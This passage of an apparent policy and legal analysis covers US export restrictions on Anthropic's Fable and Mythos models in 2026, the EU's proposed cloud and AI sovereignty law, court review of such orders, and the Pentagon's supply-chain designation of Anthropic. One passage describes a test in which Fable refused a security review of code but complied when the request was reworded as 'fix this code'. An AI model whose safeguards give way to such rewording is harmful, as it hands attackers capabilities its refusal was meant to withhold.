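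The hospital could avoid the requirement if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. With so few European providers, hospitals may use these exceptions often.

#### Timetable and budget

The regulation would enter into force 20 days after publication and generally apply a year later. Member states would have to complete their risk assessments by the date it applies and repeat them every two years. A public body that needed a new provider would then have up to 12 months to switch. If the EU published the law in June 2027, the Lyon hospital might not have to switch until the summer of 2029, three years after Anthropic's shutdown. Even June 2027 may be optimistic, because the Parliament's research service still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November 2026. *EU lawmakers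 seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) had reported on MEPs' aims for it a week earlier.

The Commission asks for a small sum from the EU budget, €34.6 million for 2028 to 2034, of which €25.2 million would pay for staff. It expects another €54.3 million in fees from public bodies that buy services jointly or share spare capacity. The work would occupy 25 people. For comparison, Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion in 2026 alone. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity, by 2030 according to one passage and in five to seven years according to another. Private investors, member states and other EU programmes would have to pay for nearly all of that expansion.

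Support for frontier models is similar. At least three member states would have to pool computing time for a project, and the EU would match their contribution if it had enough computing time to spare. The proposal does not create a separate fund for training models.

Public buyers would also have to give some credit to bids for innovative cloud services and AI systems that help build a European supply chain. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that scored zero on this criterion could still win by scoring 16 points more on price and quality.

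#### Too strict or too weak

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposal. ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from a US research centre on law and economics, objects that the highest levels wrongly equate sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains, and that such insulation is unrealistic for the services Europe needs most. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion instead expect the law to preserve the status quo, partly because the Commission treats dependence as an information security risk for each public body to manage.

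The text better supports Warso and Irion's position, because American companies can qualify for level 1 and perhaps level 2, the exceptions are wide, and the European criterion cannot determine who wins a contract. ICLE's objection is strong against level 4, but the Commission has already conceded part of it by leaving hardware out of the criteria.

The levels also grade cloud services, not AI models separately. If the Lyon hospital moved its records to a French cloud but kept sending questions to Fable, it would still lose Fable in another shutdown. The most relevant safeguard is a level 2 clause requiring providers that use foreign software to have a documented plan for replacing it if "a third country imposes restrictions". A hospital with a plan like that might have lost a few days in June instead of 18.

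### The EU's power to take a model off the market

The EU can also restrict models itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

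Under the Act, the Commission can investigate a model mainly to check whether its provider has met its duties, such as documenting the model, or to look into systemic risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. Their developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

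A typical case would start with a request for documents. If those were not enough, the Commission could evaluate the model through an API or by examining its source code. It could then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offered legally binding. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June was similar, except that the restriction came before the commitments.

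The Commission must tell the provider the exact grounds for a measure and how to challenge it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken, though in urgent cases the Commission can hear it afterwards. The provider then usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, which stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

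The grounds for requesting withdrawal are looser than this procedure suggests. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk. For withdrawal, the only stated test is that the request is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not seem to require the Commission to publish its requests, so a provider could receive one privately. But the power itself is public, so a developer in California can work out in advance whether it applies to its model.

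If the Commission used this power against Fable, only people in the EU would lose access to the model. The power lets the EU keep dangerous models out of its own market, but it cannot make a foreign company supply useful ones. The power also works poorly on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### The American export programme

The US government promotes AI exports as well as restricting them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up a programme to sell American AI abroad in complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies offer the packages, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

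A country that buys a package becomes dependent on the United States instead. This gives Washington influence, because it can threaten to cut off a supply the country needs. The packages must comply with US export controls, so buying one does not protect a country against a later "is informed" letter.

The June order made these packages harder to sell. In a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Elly Rostoum writes that the order showed allied governments that access to American AI is "a foreign policy lever" that Washington can pull on its own, immediately and without meaningful recourse. A buyer might still choose the American package as the best available, but would be sensible to ask for a lower price or keep a second supplier.

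### How long containment can hold

Containing a model works only until someone outside the government's reach has an equally good one. Open-weight models are the best measure of whether that has happened, because anyone can download them.

The cybersecurity experts who asked Washington to lift the June order wrote that Chinese open-weight models "are only months behind the best American models", as Bracy reports. Rostoum expects many Chinese systems to match Fable within months. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly already do most of what Fable does but are unlikely to match Mythos soon.

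If they are right, Commerce could have kept Fable's abilities from foreign attackers only for some months, even if it had never lifted the order. Mythos might have stayed out of their reach for longer.

These are rough judgements, and the experts and Rostoum all argued against the order, which looks less useful if the gap is short. The gap might also grow if every American company withheld its best models, because Chinese developers could no longer train on those models' answers.

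Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that containment has narrowed the gap between Chinese models and the frontier. They point out that Chinese models came closer during three years of American chip controls, and suggest that the controls forced Chinese companies to build cheaper, more open systems. The timing fits their argument, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and Chinese models might have come closer still with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

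Their evidence on customers is more direct. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users are developers who shop around, so the share among large companies is probably much lower. The June order came too late to explain most of the growth, which must have other causes, such as price. Still, an American order poses little risk to customers who already use a Chinese model.

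### The two policies compared

| | Containment | Sovereignty-oriented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The supplier loses sales and foreign users lose the service; the government pays little | Taxpayers and public bodies pay for computing, migration and sometimes worse services |
| Speed | Hours for remote access; months or years for chips | Days to switch to an open-weight model; years for procurement rules and data centres |
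| Reversibility | A government can lift an order in a day, but customers may not return | A state can drop a buying rule, but not recover what it spent on data centres |
| Effect on allies | Cuts them off too, unless the government exempts them | Protects the state that adopts it, but may shut out allied suppliers |
| Publicity of the legal basis | Ranges from published chip rules to private letters | Ranges from the EU's published proposal to China's oral instructions on chips |

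The contrast in the last row is weaker than it may seem. Under its proposal, the EU would keep a public register of recognised cloud services and publish its list of approved countries, though member states would not have to publish their risk assessments. Chinese officials were also trying to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier when they told companies to avoid the H200, but they published nothing. How public a measure is seems to depend less on whether it aims at sovereignty or containment than on whether the government is making a general rule or pressing particular companies. General rules have to be public so that people can follow them.

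#### The case for containment

Even temporary containment can be useful. For example, if a new model can find flaws in power grid software and attackers get an equivalent model six months later, engineers have those six months to repair the flaws. The government can restrict access within a day, without anyone's permission and while giving up almost nothing itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls, but they accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile state a real advantage if the model's safeguards failed.

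But defenders need the model during those six months, and the June order took it away from them too. In the test behind the order, as Rostoum describes it, researchers gave the models code with known and planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when asked to "fix this code", a request defenders make every day. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic chose to show the research, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. Although Anthropic chose her, her point does not depend on its account of the dispute.

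Letting trusted partners use the model solves much of this problem in the United States. It does less for allies, since the organisations that Commerce exempted on 26 June were all American. A flaw in a French hospital's software is as dangerous to patients as one in an American hospital's, and attackers who break into an allied network can use it to reach American networks.

Containment by nationality can also hurt the company that built the model, because it locks out many of the engineers who know how to fix it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born, and that a ban on foreign nationals therefore locks out most of their engineers. This overstates the number locked out, because many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens or permanent residents, to whom BIS's rules do not apply.

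Another order might cut off only foreigners. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic's privacy policy now says it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with an order like this one. If Anthropic can identify its users' nationality next time, Americans will keep the model. That would be better for American defenders, but it would also remove the domestic complaints that gave Washington a reason to settle quickly in June, so allies could be cut off for longer.

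#### The case for sovereignty

A state that controls its own AI doesn't need to predict why a supplier might cut it off. The June order concerned a jailbreak, but the next one could follow a trade dispute or a change of president, or Anthropic could go bankrupt. A working alternative protects the state in all of these cases. A state that has one is also more likely to get a good contract from a supplier, because it can leave.

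But sovereignty is slow and expensive, and the domestic product may be worse. A hospital that used a weaker model every day to avoid losing a better one for 18 days would be worse off. The case for sovereignty is much stronger for services that cannot stop, such as emergency dispatch, than for office software. The EU's proposal accordingly reserves the higher levels for activities related to public order.

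Chips are the hardest problem. Europe's planned gigafactories would mostly run on chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, and US export rules apply to many chips made outside the US. The EU's assurance levels do not cover hardware, so a cloud provider could reach level 4 while running on Nvidia processors. A state that relied on that provider would depend on American chips instead of another American product.

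The move still helps, because losing the supply of chips takes effect more slowly than losing access to a model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in an evening. If the US government stopped chip sales to France, the chips already in French data centres would keep running for years, though they would gradually become outdated and harder to repair. France could use that time to find another supplier or to negotiate, and it would have some leverage because the most advanced chip factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The protection is incomplete, because the US government has begun to require licences for some changes in how foreign data centres use their American chips.

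It is cheaper for most users to work with the best American model and keep an open-weight one ready. The developer in Toronto could switch to a model such as GLM-5.2 in an afternoon, and would probably notice the difference only in her hardest work. A government that did not trust Chinese models would have fewer options, since the most readily available open models are Chinese. This backup also depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights, which Beijing could restrict under its October draft.

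## What courts can review

Anthropic obeyed the June order without suing, and Commerce withdrew it before any judge ruled on it. A court could have reviewed the order, but on far fewer grounds than are available for most government decisions.

### What ECRA takes away

Most lawsuits against federal agencies use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It requires agencies to take public comments before adopting most rules and lets people sue an agency that has harmed them. A judge can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an obvious alternative or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. The agency must give the court the record it relied on.

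Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts functions under the statute from the APA's requirements for rulemaking and hearings and from its provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

The exemption rules out some of the most natural objections to the June order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, a commentary from the week after the order, gives two reasons why the order might not survive a lawsuit. Officials had improvised it without agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous, and they had not waited for the benchmarking process that the president ordered ten days earlier. Both would be good evidence of an arbitrary decision under the APA, but under ECRA they would matter only if they helped show that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lacked the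 power to act or had violated the Constitution.

### Exceeding the statute

The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a 2022 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) did not let the Commerce Department list companies for human rights abuses.

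The court considered the claim despite the APA exemption, but held that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The judges refused to suspend the listing. They thought Changji Esquel was unlikely to succeed, partly because Congress had named the protection of human rights among the purposes of export control. In 2025 the Supreme Court, quoting an earlier D.C. Circuit opinion, called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

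This test favors the government when the law is unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model remotely counts as an export, and a challenger would have to show that it clearly does not. The definition that most hurts the government's case is also in BIS's regulations, but the test requires a prohibition in the statute.

The better claim is that Commerce skipped the public process that section 4817 requires. Because that requirement is in ECRA, the exemption from the APA does not remove it. But the government needs only one valid legal basis, and it could rely on the other provision Lutnick cited, which covers military intelligence.

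### What due process can require

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this requirement to a national security decision. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks.

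Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure behind it. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, give it access to the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could keep the classified evidence secret. The ruling did not give Ralls the right to keep its wind farms, and the company later settled and sold them.

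Judge Garcia (2026) applied the same rule for the D.C. Circuit in August, when the Chinese sensor maker Hesai challenged its place on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The listing had reputational and legal consequences, so the department owed Hesai notice of the unclassified material and a meaningful chance to respond before finalizing the decision.

Anthropic got less than this in June. By its own account, it received only verbal evidence, and the letter took effect as soon as it arrived. The government would probably have argued that the matter was urgent, since due process allows a hearing to come afterwards in a real emergency. It could also have cited a 1904 Supreme Court decision holding that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is weaker for foreign engineers in Anthropic's California offices, because their work is not foreign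 trade in any ordinary sense.

Customers would have a harder time challenging an order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home, and the Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that lost access to Fable because of an order to Anthropic. Foreign customers outside the United States generally cannot claim constitutional rights.

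### Code as speech

The best-known challenges to export controls on software rest on the First Amendment. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in 1999. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on speech, because officials could refuse permission without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

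In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does. Courts usually uphold a rule aimed at what code does rather than the ideas it expresses if the rule serves an important government interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

Unlike Bernstein, Fable's users did not want to publish code. Model weights are also a poor match for Bernstein's program, because people do not read them to learn each other's ideas. The model's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Americans have a right to receive information, even from abroad, but Lutnick did not order Anthropic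 to cut off Americans.

If a court treated the answers as speech, the June order would be vulnerable. Lutnick meant it to prevent cyberattacks, but it also stopped a developer in Toronto from asking about her web page. He set no test that Anthropic could meet, which was one of the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in Bernstein's case. Even then, a judge might not act in time. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit cited the national security interest when it refused to suspend export controls on files for 3D-printed guns, and it did not decide whether the controls violated the First Amendment.

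### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The one known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Its platform depends on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not recover the competitive position it lost while the models were offline. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case.

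Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the emergency powers statute IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The APA claim had to overcome the exemption in section 4821, and Lutnick had not acted under IEEPA. The ECRA claim was probably the strongest of the three, but it had to pass the test from *Changji Esquel*.

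Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Fable came back the next day. Legion then dropped the case, and the court never ruled on the question it raised. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026), one of Legion's lawyers says that question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

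### Why short restrictions escape a ruling

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a judge must dismiss a case as moot once the challenger has nothing left to gain from a ruling. A claim for damages could keep a case from becoming moot, but the federal government is generally immune from such claims over orders restricting access to AI.

Legion could have argued that its case was still live. When a defendant voluntarily stops the disputed conduct, the case continues unless it is clear that the conduct will not recur. The Supreme Court applied this rule to national security in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had taken Yonas Fikre off the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government might still relist him for the same conduct. Lutnick gave even less assurance in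 June, since he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The restriction must be too short to litigate fully, and the same challenger must reasonably expect to face it again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short, so 18 days qualifies. Legion would have had more trouble showing that it could reasonably expect another cut-off, because Commerce had just settled with Anthropic.

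These exceptions help only a challenger willing to keep paying lawyers after the problem has gone away. Legion had its model back, and Anthropic needed the goodwill of the same officials for its next release.

Courts would have struggled to rule in time anyway. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued, which is very fast. Even at that pace, Legion would have had a ruling on 10 July, ten days after Commerce lifted the order.

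### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic had no end date, so courts had time to rule on it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

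On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

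Formal notice followed on 4 March. The department relied on two statutes with different routes to court, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington (Mayer Brown, 2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. section 3252 | 41 U.S.C. section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The Defense Department, from national security systems | Any executive agency, from its own purchases |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
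| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| What the government can withhold | Its reasons, in whole or in part | Information that would harm national security; judges can see classified evidence privately |
| Route to court | An ordinary district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won, 2–1, on 25 September |

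Hickey (2026) describes the 60-day limit in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic met the limit easily, but it had to sue before seeing the government's reasoning. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it received the written determination on 19 March, ten days after filing both cases.

#### The California ruling

In the California case, the government made little use of its power to withhold information. It filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, so Judge Rita Lin and the public could read its reasons. Those reasons were essentially the ones given in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

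Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. The government did not challenge that evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin held that the department had violated due process by giving the company no chance to correct Michael's mistake beforehand. She cited *Ralls* and found no emergency that would have excused this.

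She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Once a company shows that its protected speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government must prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after signing the memorandum, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

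Lin also thought the statute did not support the designation, because it concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department had also failed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for his ban on all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the company's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

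In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit had left the listing in place while the Defense Department redid the process. Lin instead set aside Anthropic's designation because its faults were substantive as well as procedural. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but it does not explain why the department needed to go further.

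#### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the parallel designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court called Anthropic's questions "novel and difficult", including what makes a security interest urgent enough to justify shortened procedures.

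In early June, the US Department of Defense reviewed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation at the company's request and kept it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Both sides agreed that the court could still decide the case.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that they found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

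The two courts disagreed about motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms, not to its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The timing doesn't show which was the motive, because Anthropic refused the terms and criticised them in the same public statement. Michael's memorandum supports both readings, since he complained about both the contract terms and the press. But his complaints about the press are hard to explain if speech played no part, which favours Lin's reading.

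The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes. Lin's judgment removes the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's wider ban, but the department can still exclude Anthropic under section 4713.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

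The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

The outcome also matters for export controls. Lin's findings under the APA would not help a company challenging a letter from Commerce, because ECRA excludes APA claims. Her findings on retaliation and due process might help. The D.C. Circuit's ruling binds the district court where Legion sued. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so it could bring its own case before the California court instead.

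### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can also restrict a model without an order, by asking its developer to hold it back. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may argue for their views and criticise others, but they may not punish or suppress someone's speech by threatening a company with their legal powers.

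To decide whether an official coerced a company, judges look at her words and tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. None of these factors is decisive alone.

The White House's June request that OpenAI limit its release of GPT-5.6 is a difficult case under this test. The government clearly had power over OpenAI, and Commerce had used the same power against Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI publicly regretted the limit, but the public doesn't know exactly what officials said or whether they mentioned consequences. A court would probably not find coercion on the public evidence.

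The calls to Anthropic on 12 June, which set a 90-minute deadline and followed a threat of export controls, were closer to coercion. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model in response, few people would have called the decision voluntary.

Even so, a threat is not automatically illegal. An official may threaten to use a legal power for its proper purpose, as when a health inspector tells a restaurant to clean its kitchen or close. The June calls would be unlawful if Commerce had no power to carry out the threat, or if officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions. *Vullo* concerns the second possibility, but a request to delay a model because it is good at hacking does not obviously target anyone's opinions. Lin cited *Vullo* in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where hostility to the company's views was much easier to prove.

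A developer that has agreed to a request also has little reason to sue, and its customers may be unable to. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The users had not shown that the platforms acted because of the officials rather than on their own judgement, or that this was likely to happen to them again. A company that had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 would need to prove the same things about OpenAI, but the government refuses to release records that include its messages to AI developers about who gets early access.

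## What Congress and the public can learn, and the case for secrecy

A customer that lost access to a model can seek the reason without suing, because anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A few members of Congress can demand records under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), but they usually can't publish what they find.

### The confidentiality clause

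ECRA requires the Commerce Department to withhold licensing records, and many other records, unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The rule, section 4820(h) in the U.S. Code, covers information "submitted or obtained" in connection with licence applications, reporting requirements, enforcement or "other operations" under the statute, including requests for advice, the answers to them, and evidence from investigations.

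FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. The Supreme Court's *Statutory Appendix* shows that a statute passed since 2009 must cite this exemption to qualify. ECRA does so. Unlike most other exemptions, Exemption 3 doesn't require an agency to reasonably foresee that release would cause harm, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could withhold an old licence for a chip that nobody sells any more.

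The clause less clearly covers an "is informed" letter. BIS writes the letter itself, so it has not "obtained" it from anyone, and telling a company that it needs a licence is different from deciding its application. Commerce would probably rely on the words "other operations" and on the listed example "license determinations". A requester would still have a decent argument for seeing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, with any confidential company information removed. If Commerce has a copy of Amazon's report on Fable, the clause almost certainly protects it.

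Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but not from section 552, which contains FOIA. That section also requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules and interpretations in the Federal Register. An agency can't use an unpublished rule or interpretation against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. Anthropic had notice because it received the letter. But if Commerce has decided that using any American model from abroad is an export, other developers could argue that it had to publish that interpretation.

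FOIA covers only agency records. A telephone call produces no record unless somebody takes notes. The D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Act, so FOIA does not cover the council's own files on the November chip rule, although BIS may have copies of some of them.

### What Congress can demand

BIS must give any information it has obtained under the export regulations to the chairman or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction who asks for it. The main committees are the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Other members of Congress have no such right, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also has access.

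Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's ranking member, used this power in a letter dated 17 July, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released. She demanded every "is informed" letter since May 2025 on whether companies need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to firms based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. She also asked for all drafts of a BIS guidance document, because BIS had changed the document's filename online without explanation. The old filename referred to the rule on chip factories, which Warren believed BIS had accidentally made unenforceable. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks describes a joint demand by Meeks and Warren, under the same power, for information on AI chip sales to China.

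Warren's July request covered chips, so it would not have produced the Anthropic letters. No chairman or ranking member seems to have publicly used the power to get those letters.

The statute sets no penalty for ignoring a request. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority normally controls that decision, and a ranking member most needs the information when the majority isn't interested. Courts also haven't settled whether a ranking member could sue. The D.C. Circuit allowed House Democrats to sue under a similar statute in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after they dropped the case. Congress has more leverage through funding. S&P Global reports that BIS was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July.

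Members who receive confidential company information may not disclose it unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House committee's release of chip licences in November shows that this can happen. Without that determination, a senator who finds the evidence behind an order weak can't publish the confidential parts to prove that it is.

Private letters also avoid a routine way Congress learns about export controls. Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify the Banking and Foreign Affairs committees and explain why. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so it doesn't require this notice. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 1316 Signed into Law* (2025) records a newer duty to report every year on applications for dual-use licences. But Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually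 Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already have requested everything in these reports. The reports would also contain little about a company that switched off its product instead of applying for a licence.

Even the older reporting duties depend on someone checking that they are met. In a letter of 29 July, also released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren had to ask for BIS's 2024 annual report, which she said ECRA required.

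### Three letters and few answers

On 16 June, four days after the order, Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning behind it. Senator Angus King said he had not seen a full justification and was "a little skeptical", given the administration's known antipathy to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

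Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary. Commerce does not seem to have published a reply, though it may have briefed the members privately. The public has learned some of the answers in other ways:

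| What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|
| The legal authorities for the order (question 1) | The two provisions in the letter, through Bloomberg |
| Whether Commerce followed the process in section 4817 (2) | Kessler's statement that no interagency review was required |
| The facts and technical evaluations behind it (3, 4) | No evaluation by the government |
| Whether other models have the same capability, and whether Commerce tested them by the same standard (5) | Anthropic's own tests of other models |
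| When officials first raised concerns, and whether Anthropic had a chance to respond (6, 7) | Press accounts of the calls on 12 June, and Anthropic's version |
| The criteria and timing for lifting the order or granting a licence, and who decides (8–11) | Anthropic's three commitments, after Lutnick had lifted the order |
| Whether other developers will receive such letters, and whether Commerce will make a public rule (12) | Kessler's expectation that public standards will follow |

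Kessler gave his answers at a House Foreign Affairs hearing on 14 July. Asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Three weeks later, the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models and kept it private.

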